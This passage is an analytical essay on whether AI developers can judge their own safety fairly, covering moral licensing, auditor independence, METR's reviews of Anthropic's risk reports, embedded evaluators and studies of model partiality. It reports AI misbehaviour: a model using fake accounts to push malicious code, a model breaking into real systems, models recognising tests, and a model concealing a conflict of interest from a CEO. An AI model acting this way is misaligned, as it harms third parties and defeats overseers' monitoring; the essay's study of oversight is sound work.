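| What it shows | Progress toward a goal | Commitment to the goal | Depends on how leaders talk about it |
| Audience | Someone is watching | No clear effect either way without an audience | Usually large |

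The evidence for most of these ideas is also weak. When two researchers repeated the study behind the rows on time and character, people who remembered a good deed gave more to charity, not less. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that drew attention to the act and studies that drew attention to the person's character. On average, real good deeds led to consistency and imagined ones to licensing, as the idea about cost predicts, but this difference was no longer reliable after they accounted for other differences between the studies.

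The theory of credentials predicts the most licensing when the later act is ambiguous and in the same field as the good deed, as when a careful company releases a model after thin testing. Ferguson and colleagues found slight consistency rather than licensing under those conditions, and no clear effect when they defined ambiguity differently. So the form of licensing that seems to fit AI companies best has little support from the experiments.

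### A developer with a large safety team

None of these studies looked at an AI company, and applying them to one is difficult because safety work can justify taking a risk. If a developer finds a reliable way to detect deception in its models, it can sensibly release a model it would have held back a year earlier. A good record is also evidence that a doubtful decision had a good reason behind it. Staff are licensing themselves only if they allow more risk than the safety work justifies.

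Licensing would be easiest to identify after a good deed that has no bearing on the decision at hand. Suppose a company wins praise for a paper on the inner workings of an old model, and its managers then accept fewer tests of a new one. If this happened after most such successes, and the new models were no less dangerous, licensing would be a reasonable explanation. If a consistency effect were at work instead, managers would ask for more tests after the praise, or turn down a release on evidence they used to accept.

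A good act followed by a risky one may not be a case of licensing. Xiao and colleagues mention evidence that people who expect to do something dubious build up their moral credentials beforehand. A company might announce a safety grant the week before a risky release for the same reason, which would be public relations, not bias. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the licensing and consistency theories about equally well. After years of safety work, it dropped its promise to pause, as licensing would predict, and then delayed a training run, as consistency would predict. But competition could explain the dropped promise, and a technical problem could explain the delay.

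Even real licensing wouldn't make safety work useless. *Net effects of moral licensing*, from the Swiss university UniDistance, describes experiments there in which people gave less to charity after an earlier donation, but repeated chances to give could still raise the total. Suppose a safety team lowers r_own from 16 percent to 12, and the staff then relax and let it rise to 13 while believing it is still 12. The limit in the opening example is 15 percent, so the team's work would still move the company from doing more harm than good to doing more good than harm, despite the staff's mistake about the figure.

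A company could test this with an experiment like Monin and Miller's. It would randomly assign half the participating employees to write about the company's best safety work and the other half to write about its offices. All of them would then read the files on some past release decisions, with the outcomes removed, and say which models they would have released. Those who wrote about safety should approve more releases than the others if licensing occurs, or fewer if people try to act consistently with past good conduct. Some employees would answer in front of colleagues and others anonymously, to check whether an audience matters.

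If the true effect is 0.18, Anthropic would need nearly 1,000 volunteers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, though about 120 would be enough for an effect of 0.51. It has enough staff for the larger study, but far fewer people who decide on releases. Asking each person to judge several doubtful releases in a row would also help separate the two forms of licensing, because people who rely on credit should become stricter as they use it up, while people who rely on credentials should not.

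## Audits and what makes a judge independent

A company that ran this experiment would also decide what the results meant and who got to see them. Businesses have the same problem with their accounts, because managers who report their own profits are tempted to exaggerate them. The traditional remedy is to have outside accountants audit the figures. Audits have failed often enough that we can learn a good deal from them about which outsiders to trust.

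### Accountants who come round to the client

A company usually chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that auditors in this position can't be impartial.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) returned to the problem after the Enron scandal, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Their explanation, which they call "moral seduction", is that a conflict of interest compromises professionals who often don't realize how far it has gone. This can happen without a bribe, because accounting leaves a lot to judgment, such as when to count a sale, and an auditor who wants to keep a client will tend to find the client's judgments reasonable. An auditor who has approved a doubtful figure one year also has a reason to approve a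 similar one the next, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake.

The mock accountants described earlier were playing a role, but real ones behave in a similar way. Steven Salterio and Christopher Koch gave 144 German auditors, all with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions, a case containing errors and tricky judgment calls, according to Newswise. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the corrections in light of their merger talks. In another, they said outright that the auditor should waive any further changes, and that keeping the job depended on the merger. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University reports that pressure from the client reduced the auditors' scrutiny of aggressive accounting, and so did pressure from their own firm. The auditors who cared most about client relationships proposed the smallest corrections.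 (Salterio and Koch measured that attitude and didn't assign it, so these auditors may have differed in other ways too.)

Moore and colleagues also tried to explain why such an obvious conflict of interest is so common. A few large accounting firms gain a lot from the arrangement and defend it every year, while millions of investors each lose a little and pay attention only after a scandal. If AI follows the same cycle, developers will offer the most oversight just after something goes wrong, and it will matter a lot whether they can quietly withdraw it later.

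### Pollution readings in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best test of whether a different arrangement produces more honest auditors. From 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, despite strict formal rules. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

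All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, switched to a system with four changes:

- Chance decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that there was a 20 percent chance of such a back-check.
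- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

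About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Each plant in the new system got all four changes at once, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. One study they cite compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests that it matters who pays. Another, of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely, so paying a judge well may achieve little if nobody checks the judge's work.

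Auditors in Gujarat who invented readings without taking measurements knew the readings were false, whereas the staff of an AI company may sincerely believe their biased judgments. The Gujarat experiment is therefore mainly evidence about lying. Rewards for accuracy may do less against sincere bias, since they didn't eliminate it in Mayraz's farmers and bakers or the competitive debaters. Random assignment and central payment are more promising, because they remove the auditor's reason to want a particular answer.

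Back-checks also need something that people can measure twice, and no instrument measures r_own. They work better when there are many readings to check. If an auditor invents 15 readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being back-checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent. Someone who issues a single verdict on an AI company each year would face only a 20 percent chance of a check that year. Checking the verdict would mean breaking it into many smaller claims, such as the claim that the company's monitoring covers every place where its staff use a model.

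### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

A judge may be independent in some ways but not in others. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work. For an AI company, independence also depends on how much the judge can see and who decides what the public may read.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it hadn't noticed was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. Its previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice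 an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Whatever bias the company has didn't prevent it from reporting a higher risk or disclosing the gap.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

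This agreement barely supports the lesser-evil argument. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to do much damage, it would be equally low at a careless company with equally weak models. The agreement also becomes less reassuring as the models improve, and r_own concerns a system much more powerful than any METR reviewed.

The table compares the terms of METR's work with those in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used their models for free.

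| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judge | The plant | Chance | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | METR's donors, with equipment and office space from Anthropic |
| Who repeats the judge's work | Almost nobody | A technical agency | Nobody | Nobody so far |
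| What the judge can see | The plant, on three visits a year | The same | Anthropic's private risk report | Much of what an employee can see |
| Who controls publication | Auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The same | Anthropic could veto or redact anything | Anthropic can redact evidence but not veto conclusions |

Anthropic didn't use its veto over the October review and made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved a method after hearing from the company, but kept all its conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers who want people to read their work may soften it in advance. But METR doesn't seem to have been very timid, since it had already publicly criticized Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting the company's conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR 2026). It then published an updated review alongside the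 original review, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

### What the public couldn't read

METR saw much more for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, the company gave it internal training data, time with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

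This access revealed a subtle difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, the public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

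The public sentence is literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it is more reassuring than the private version, and a sincere employee could easily have preferred it for that reason without realizing it. Only someone who had read both versions could point out the difference.

METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company that sets a threshold and also decides whether its models have crossed it has the same freedom as the engineers who rerun only the tests they fail.

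Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. By METR's own account, readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

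Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. On the lesser-evil view, this is a real safety reason, because helping a reckless rival raises the danger. But a company that cared only about profit would want the same redactions, and readers can't tell from the blacked-out lines which motive was behind them. A second evaluator, one that Anthropic hadn't chosen, could read the same evidence and publish only whether it supported METR's conclusions. This would be the closest equivalent to a Gujarat back-check and would reveal nothing to competitors.

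Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has already played something like this role. It gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic published its assessment at the same time as an independent report on the incident. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have realized someone was testing them. The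 first explanation is much more comforting for a developer, and if only one report had been published, the public might not have known about the disagreement.

### Evaluators with desks in the office

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and proposed that every frontier developer do the same. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

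The case for moving in is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model mostly just before its public release, when it might already have been at work inside the company for months. A misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors and restricts its models, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone. And models increasingly recognize tests, so good behavior in a test may say little about behavior elsewhere. (Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.)

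Evaluators who share an office with the people they judge may come to adopt their views. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

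The bank supervisors whom Amodei takes as a model had this problem too. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University studied supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they worked in, and one person told him the deference had set in within three weeks.

One person therefore can't easily have both access and distance, but different people could supply them. METR's six staff at Anthropic could gather the evidence, and colleagues who have never worked there could read it and write the verdict. METR could also replace the six every year or so. Rotation by itself didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, but those auditors depended on the plants for their fees.

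Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services that use Claude. Its conflict of interest resembles that of accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited. Hugging Face has the opposite interest, because it distributes models that compete with Claude. These interests needn't disqualify either company. If both reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it than if only one had.

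### What a law can fix

Anthropic can end these arrangements at any time, whereas a legal duty would still apply if it changed its mind. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

However, Gujarat also required audits by law, and many of the reports were false. The results in Illinois will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats some of their work. Audited organizations tend to resist reforms in these areas. After Enron, the US Congress created a body to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly.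 Congress didn't require this, and American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, thinks it is too early to discuss auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standard, verifiable claims about safety, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Developers report their models' results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to pass them. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be.

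Gujarat's technical agency could catch a false reading because everyone agreed on how to measure smoke and wastewater. An auditor of an AI company can similarly check whether the company ran the tests it said it ran, reported every incident, and kept its security promises. But there is no agreed way to measure r_own yet, so an auditor's estimate of it is also a judgment, which may be less biased than the company's but still badly wrong.

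### A company's own model as judge

Companies increasingly ask AI models to do the judging. In a section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. Although a model owns no shares and has no career to protect, its maker trained it, and two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that it is a more neutral judge than an employee.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models are more lenient toward the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 differently worded requests. Some requests concerned a story's accuracy, and others what it revealed about the company or its chief executive. Other AI models, which weren't told which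 model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favorable they were to the company.

A model might describe its maker kindly because it describes every company kindly, or because its maker's scandals are mild. Finke and Casper's method removes both effects. Suppose Claude's answers score 0.60 on stories about Anthropic and 0.50 on stories about other companies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If answers from other companies' models score 0.55 and 0.50 on the same two sets of stories, then 0.05 of Claude's 0.10 gap comes from the stories and the other 0.05 is partiality.

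| Company | Estimated partiality | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else. On the five-point scale, xAI's models favored their maker by about 0.6 points and Anthropic's by about 0.2. A user would not notice a tilt this small in one conversation. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google, so building a useful model doesn't seem to require partiality toward its maker.

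Audits can't show what causes the bias. A company might train it in on purpose. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be cautious about causing the company reputational or financial harm through its own actions, though it also says that Claude shouldn't privilege the company's interests when helping users. A model might also develop on its own the goal of protecting its maker. Or it might learn the bias from documents written by employees, which are probably favorable to the company. In that case, a company that asks its own model for a second opinion could be getting its employees' opinion again.

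The newest models were the least partial at all four companies where Finke and Casper found the bias. The bias may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included speculation that the user was testing the model, for example with invented documents that made Anthropic look bad.

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested loyalty to a boss by having eight models advise a fictional company whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either just above the target or $30,000 below it. The models had to recommend whether to cut a research program or delay a marketing campaign, either of which would raise income now but harm the company later. Two sentences in each model's instructions specified whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside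 auditor. All the models were told to be objective.

Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.065), though it was clearer when the chief executive was compared with the board and the auditor combined. A follow-up with four of the models gave stronger evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The bonus made no detectable difference when the decision concerned equipment that didn't affect operating income.

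In one case, a model worked out in its private reasoning that ending the research would secure the bonus, and noted that the bonus shouldn't be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended ending the research without telling the chief executive about the bonus. The study by So and Imas also found that disclosing the conflict of interest didn't eliminate the effect, much as disclosure doesn't eliminate bias in human advisers.

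The effect was modest, and only five of the eight models showed it clearly. Those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. (Imas works at Google DeepMind.) After pilot tests, So and Imas picked the models and included some they expected to show the effect, so five in eight isn't an estimate of how common it is among AI models in general. Still, an AI company's internal model typically works for people who own a lot of the company's shares.

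Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A loyal model could tilt this number either way, since a high figure might impress investors and a low one might calm regulators. Mowshowitz quotes a list of complaints about Anthropic in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin counts the 26 percent against the company.

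Rater bias is less likely to explain the rise than the level. If a rater always exaggerates by five percentage points, the exaggeration cancels out in a comparison of August with February, and a bias of the size that Finke and Casper found would not turn 1 percent into 26 percent. But the comparison is less reliable if the company changes the rating model in between, because the new model may give higher or lower ratings than the old one would in the same case.

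Anthropic could reduce the problem by hiding its own name from the raters. Finke and Casper found no sign that the models scoring the answers favored their own makers when they weren't told who had produced each one. Hiding the name won't work for Claude's review of the risk report, because 186 pages about Anthropic's safeguards would identify the company. Anthropic could also have other companies' models rate the same work without sending its secrets to a competitor, since Alibaba, Google and Meta all offer models that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

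### What insiders know

Staff at Anthropic can reasonably object that outsiders, human or AI, know much less than they do, so an outsider's estimate might be unbiased but too poorly informed to be useful.

Whether an outsider does better depends on the size of the insiders' bias. In the opening example, the company's true risk is 16 percent and its staff believe it is 10, which is six points too low. Suppose that individual staff estimates also scatter around 10 percent by two points. An insider's typical error is then √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 points. An unbiased outsider with a typical error of five points does slightly better despite knowing much less. If the insiders were only three points too low, their typical error would be about 3.6 points, and the objection would be right.

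Averaging more people's judgments reduces error more for outsiders than for insiders. The average of a hundred insiders would still be six points off, because they all err in the same direction. The average of four outsiders would have a typical error of only 2.5 points if their errors were independent. Four evaluators who are friends, read the same documents and work in the same building would probably share some errors.

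Insiders know more, but that doesn't always lead them to an answer. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the recent speedup came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR thought that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The two speedups can differ because an engineer can finish a task in an hour and then wait a week for a training run. But someone who relied on the staff's experience of their own work would have badly overestimated how fast the models were improving.

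Outsiders can also help by making insiders look again. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The search had missed a set of records that the company already had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed these records only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

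## Testing the comparison between companies

METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's or Google's models posed a higher one. A company could pass every audit and still be wrong to judge itself the lesser evil, because an audit covers one company and doesn't compare it with its rivals.

### Seven experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to grade AI companies side by side. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and how well the company protects whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey,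 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the headings within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4.

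| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead. Anthropic's letter grade was at least as high as every rival's in all six areas, so it would come first under almost any weighting. This partly answers the worry that each company can win on its own definition of "responsible".

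But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI came mostly from governance, current harms and openness. The two companies got the same grade in existential safety, the area closest to r_own. That area covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its safety research. Anthropic's lead over xAI is about five times its lead over OpenAI, so the ranking supports Anthropic's lesser-evil judgment much better if the company mainly displaces xAI.

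The experts relied on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it had to assume official reports were truthful, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good ones secret. It doesn't publish each expert's grades, so outsiders can't check whether the experts disagreed by more than the 0.38 points between Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could also earn credit for returning the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had organized.

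The graders may have interests of their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent people with serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group whose chief strategy officer, Nathan Calvin, is a prominent critic of Anthropic. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, didn't grade anyone, but he signed the MisAnthropic Statement in November. These connections make Anthropic's first place more credible, because anyone who wanted to mark the company down had plenty of opportunity. On the other hand, experts who fear extinction may favor companies that talk about it as they do, and the panel criticized Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

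Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes open models like its own. Businesses that download a Mistral model can add whatever safety controls they need, and Mistral thinks it is dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

This objection is right about some of the grading. One heading covers whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is almost impossible to prevent once anyone can download the model. The institute also concedes that its grades for current harms leave out concentration of power, the danger Mistral cares about most. But Alibaba and Z.ai release open models too, and both scored higher than Mistral. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and the experts faulted Mistral for not having one.

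The experts graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so even the best company could do badly. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and panelists called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". The grades also don't translate into probabilities. In the opening example, the company must be more than five percentage points safer than its rival to justify taking part, but a lead of 0.38 grade points could correspond to a margin of one percentage point or ten.

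### Letting the rivals vote

Staff at the companies compete for the same customers and often used to be colleagues, so they know things about each other's companies that no outside panel does. Their opinions of the other companies may therefore be useful, even though their opinions of their own are suspect. In this invented example, three companies rate their own and each other's carefulness out of 10.

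| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Average without self-ratings | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Each company ranks itself first. A rates itself two points above the average rating the others give it, and B and C rate themselves three points above theirs. All three are biased, but if the outside averages are accurate, A is right to think it is the most careful.

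Greek commanders unintentionally ran this test after beating the Persian fleet at Salamis. According to Herodotus, each cast two votes, for first and second place, to decide who deserved the prize for valor. Each put himself first, and most put Themistocles second.

Dropping the self-ratings doesn't remove a bias against a particular rival. If B and C both mark A down by two points because it is the competitor they fear most, A's average falls to 5 and B wins. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's staff think about OpenAI suggests this is a real danger. Raters who have worked at two of the companies and hold no shares in either would be better, though there may be few of them. An easier question for everyone else is which company they would want to lead the field if their own closed.

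### What words and acts are worth

Actions offer another way to compare companies. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an action should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company is careful ÷ chance of it if the company is careless)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company is careful. The company then describes itself as careful, as would 95 percent of careful companies and 80 percent of careless ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, 380 of the 400 careful ones and 480 of the 600 careless ones would describe themselves that way. The outsider should therefore raise the estimate to 380/860, or 44 percent.

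Now suppose that the company does something that 60 percent of careful companies would do and only 20 percent of careless ones. That describes 240 careful companies and 120 careless ones, so the estimate rises to 240/360, or 67 percent. An outsider who sees a company pass up the same opportunity should lower the estimate to 25 percent. (All these percentages are invented.)

An act is a costly signal only if its cost deters careless companies. If the act also brings in customers or keeps regulators away, careless companies will do it too. If 50 percent of them did it instead of 20 percent, the estimate would rise only to 44 percent, no higher than after the company's description of itself. An outsider therefore has to ask how much the act cost, what the company got in return, and whether a less careful rival would have made the same choice.

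Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader, so the same call would be stronger evidence from a company in fourth place. Amodei's call is still some evidence, because a leader who expects to pull further ahead would lose something by agreeing to slow down.

### Amodei and Calvin compare lists

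In October 2026, Amodei and Calvin argued about this kind of evidence. Anthropic had just responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill, and Calvin complained on October 19 that the company was still not engaging with the central issue. He listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company it was. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's list.

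The table lists Amodei's nine decisions, following Mowshowitz's summary. The last column gives possible benefits to the company, which may not have been its motives.

| Decision | What it cost | How it may have served Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political trouble at a time when AI regulation was unpopular | The law makes rivals publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic already did |
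| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Customers who find them annoying | Less chance of blame for an attack |
| Holding Mythos back from general release | About four months of wider sales and part of its lead | Less chance of blame for cyberattacks |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Very little | Publicity and influence over new laws |
| Refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models | A contract and the government's goodwill | Respect from staff and customers |
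| Supporting export controls | Possible friction with chip companies | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Their business | Fewer chances for Chinese rivals to copy its models |
| Publishing long reports on its models | Staff time, and material for critics | A reputation for openness |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill shortly before its listing |

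Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon is probably the strongest piece of evidence. Anthropic lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a company that cared only about money would have been very tempted to sign. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence about r_own, because a company can have firm views on weapons and still be careless about training a superintelligence.

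The biological safeguards are good evidence for a different reason. Every developer would like to avoid blame for an attack, so self-interest should lead them all to similar safeguards. But Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's safeguards as a selling point against it, which means that at least some of them chose to be less strict. Outsiders could check this by sending the same requests to every company's models and counting the refusals. (Anthropic's failure to notice an eleven-month gap in one of these safeguards counts the other way.)

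Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, existed in February, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, because by October the company was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws. The delay gave defenders a few months to prepare, but it didn't necessarily slow the race, since a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

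Anthropic's support for export controls is some evidence that it differs from OpenAI. Supporting them seems easy for an American company with Chinese competitors, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI, which has the same competitors, stopped doing so. The essay and the gift of stock are weaker evidence, because an essay requires little sacrifice and the gift, however generous, does little to make AI safer. The long reports fall somewhere in between. The experts behind the Index gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, so publishing a lot doesn't separate Anthropic from them very clearly.

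Calvin's first four items concern Anthropic's growth:

- It has a team designing its own chips.
- It has made deals for $500 billion of computing.
- Claude leads 26 percent of its AI development work.
- It spends heavily on computing to speed up its own research.

Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. Both a careless company and a careful one that believed in leading the field would do all four, so they are weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is. They matter more for *a*, the extra risk from racing, because each puts pressure on rivals to speed up, which Amodei's answer doesn't address.

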